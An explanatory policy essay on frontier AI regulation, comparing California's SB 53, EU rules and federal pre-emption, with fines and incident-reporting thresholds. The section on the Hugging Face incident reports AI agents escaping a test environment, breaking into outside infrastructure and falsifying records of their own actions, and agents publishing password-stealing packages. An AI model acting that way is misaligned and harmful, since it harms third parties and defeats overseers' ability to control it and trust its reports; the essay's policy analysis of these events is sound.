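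Suppose this developer's framework requires it to delay a new model for a month, and the delay would cost 1 per cent of the month's revenue, or about $42 million. A $1 million fine would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the fine were certain. Under the European rules, a chance of slightly under 3 per cent of receiving the maximum fine would be enough. The Commission may never impose the maximum, but even for a fine of 1 per cent of annual revenue, the chance would only have to be about 8 per cent.

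California's flat fine also takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million needs about 18 hours to earn $1 million. The law therefore puts the least financial pressure on the largest companies, which are the most likely to have the most dangerous models.

SB 53 may still influence developers through their reputations. In the worked example, the developer lost far more from damage to its reputation than from the fine. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would attract more attention than a critic's complaint, and a court could establish whether the accusation was true. Employees who know that the law protects them may also be more willing to report a violation.

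### Fuller documents

Companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months before the Commission could start enforcing the European rules.

The content of OpenAI's document also suggests that regulation shaped it. The company promised to assess each new model for the four systemic risks that the European Code specifies: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The Seoul deadline affected which companies published a framework at all, and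 legal duties seem to have also affected what OpenAI promised.

It is less clear that they changed what OpenAI did next. The new framework commits the company to placing each model in one of three risk tiers for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The reports on its June, July and September releases used the Preparedness Framework instead of the new one and contained no tiers for any of the four dangers.

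OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the reports, but OpenAI may have assigned them without publishing them, or its lawyers may argue that equivalent tests satisfy the law. Only the attorney general can take the matter to court. If the court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

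### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Some falsified the records of their own actions. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved.

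Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. LawAI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute did too, so even specialist testers can lose control of the agents they test.

California had a law in force that required developers to report critical safety incidents, and the state said this one fell below its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident, as LawAI explains:

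- Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

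Nobody died at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The falsified records might fit the category for deception, but LawAI points out that a developer can't judge with confidence whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. The late change that limited some categories to actual harm also made the law less useful as a warning system, because the state loses the chance to learn from a model's escape before an escape kills someone.

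Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original one, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and pay for yearly audits. Those requirements might have revealed the problem sooner, but it is less clear that they would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the Act clearly required it to. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users'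 passwords.

A company that can choose which incidents to report will tend to report those that are about to become public anyway. LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would remove much of that choice by requiring developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if no harm results. The state could also investigate incidents itself and warn other developers exposed to the same weakness.

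Developers can avoid a stricter reporting duty by not looking for incidents, so LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting them. It also suggests that European regulators should treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, much as aviation rules protect people who report their own mistakes. The protection can't be too broad, though, or a careless developer could escape punishment for a serious accident by admitting to it.

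### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

After the incident, OpenAI faced a lawsuit, and Newsom issued an executive order asking officials to recommend a broader definition of reportable incidents. LawAI considers it arguable that AI break-ins violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but courts would first have to decide what counts as intent when software carried out the attack. LawAI wants Congress to extend the act to companies that recklessly let their agents break in.

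In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that escapes onto the internet without breaking into anything, or a foreign government that steals a model's weights.

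OpenAI may have made the request because it learned from the accident, but it also had commercial reasons. It had already committed to better monitoring, so it would lose less if its competitors had to pay for the same precautions. And a company that proposes a moderate amendment may prevent a harsher one, as Maxwell and colleagues would predict. We can't tell these motives apart from the request alone, but legislators can see that the proposed definition is narrow without knowing the motive.

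### Do these laws reward vague promises?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer decides most of what the framework contains. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that promises to place every model in a numbered tier can break the law by leaving out a model's tier, but it could hardly break the law if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures".

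Suppose two developers write frameworks, one with 20 promises that an outsider can check and the other with 2. If each promise has a 5 per cent chance of being broken in a given year, the specific framework leads to an average of one violation a year and the vague one to one every ten years. If every violation is detected and fined $1 million, the specific framework costs an extra $900,000 a year on average, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. If the fine is $1.5 billion per violation, the extra cost is $1.35 billion a year.

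Higher fines would therefore make the problem worse if the law let companies decide what to promise. A legislature that wants large penalties has to set some of the requirements itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the related criticism that no American law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat by listing subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company sets thresholds and protects its model weights. A developer that makes a major change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement would make it harder to abandon a promise quietly, but it wouldn't have stopped any of the revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

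AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) takes a similar view of SB 53. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and uses their disclosures to write better rules later. According to the report, California still has to decide how much detail to expect in a framework.

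This is a reasonable defence of a first law if a second one follows. The state also has to be able to verify what companies disclose. California learns about the risks of internal models from assessments the companies design themselves, so a company that assesses less also discloses less. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would help if the frameworks are specific enough to check.

### The case against regulation

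Opponents of these laws often begin with their cost. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that a few large states are imposing expensive rules on the whole country and endangering American leadership in AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He thinks a federal law could benefit both consumers and the industry, but only if it replaced the state laws.

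The patchwork argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for the three frontier laws, which resemble each other. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours. KPMG (2026) suggests that the laws could together become a national standard in practice. Costs would rise more if each state demanded its own audit, or if dozens of states adopted conflicting definitions. Based on the earlier estimates of compliance cost, companies of this size can probably afford the paperwork.

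Fixed costs threaten small firms more than large ones, and large firms may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. The revenue threshold in SB 53 is meant to protect small firms from this. But a start-up with little revenue and a lot of investors' money could train a very capable model and still avoid most of the law's duties.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection to strict rules than to the present ones. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that constantly changing requirements would waste America's large lead over China in private investment. American companies will not lose that lead by publishing a framework and reporting accidents, but a rule that kept a finished model off the market for months might shrink it, unless Chinese developers faced something similar. Rules can bind foreign companies that sell in the same market, as the EU's do, but they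 are hard to enforce on a model whose weights anyone can download.

Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage these risks alone. A hospital regulator knows far more about hospitals than OpenAI does. But industry regulators would not have caught the escape in July, which happened during a developer's own test, before any customer was involved.

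Evidence already supports the objection that rules go out of date. Seven months after SB 53 took effect, a major incident occurred that its definition of an incident didn't cover. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may also miss dangerous models. LawAI notes that public data don't show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold, and it expects more efficient training methods to produce dangerous abilities below it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that a definition can be too broad and burden fairly harmless models.

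Legislators can make AI laws easier to update. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). LawAI would go further by letting the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident without a new law, and by applying the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much computing they required. Such flexibility gives officials more power and companies less certainty. Without it, though, each change has to wait for legislators, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that binding law is difficult to change.

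### Washington's position

The US government spent much of 2025 trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. House Republicans later considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill and then pulled back, according to the DC Journal. In December Trump issued an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months later some states were increasingly passing them anyway.

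An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. But the prospect of federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, gives them a reason to put off expensive preparations.

Administration officials spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, but their attitude changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. In early June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. The next day OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law (Khan, 2026), which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. By September Altman was also calling for federal regulation and for help arranging an international slowdown that would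 include China.

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. The most developed proposal is a draft of the Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require independent assessment of frontier developers. Of the three states, only Illinois requires this. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed another framework in October.

Much of the disagreement is about pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law. Bullock considers the Obernolte and Trahan draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A separate paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress override state rules only where a strong federal rule covers the same function, such as testing models for catastrophic risks.

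A single federal law could set a better common minimum standard than three states can, and Congress could set fines large enough to matter to the biggest companies. But a weak federal law with broad pre-emption would remove existing state penalties. It would also end the threat of stricter state laws, which has given developers a reason to act before they are forced to.
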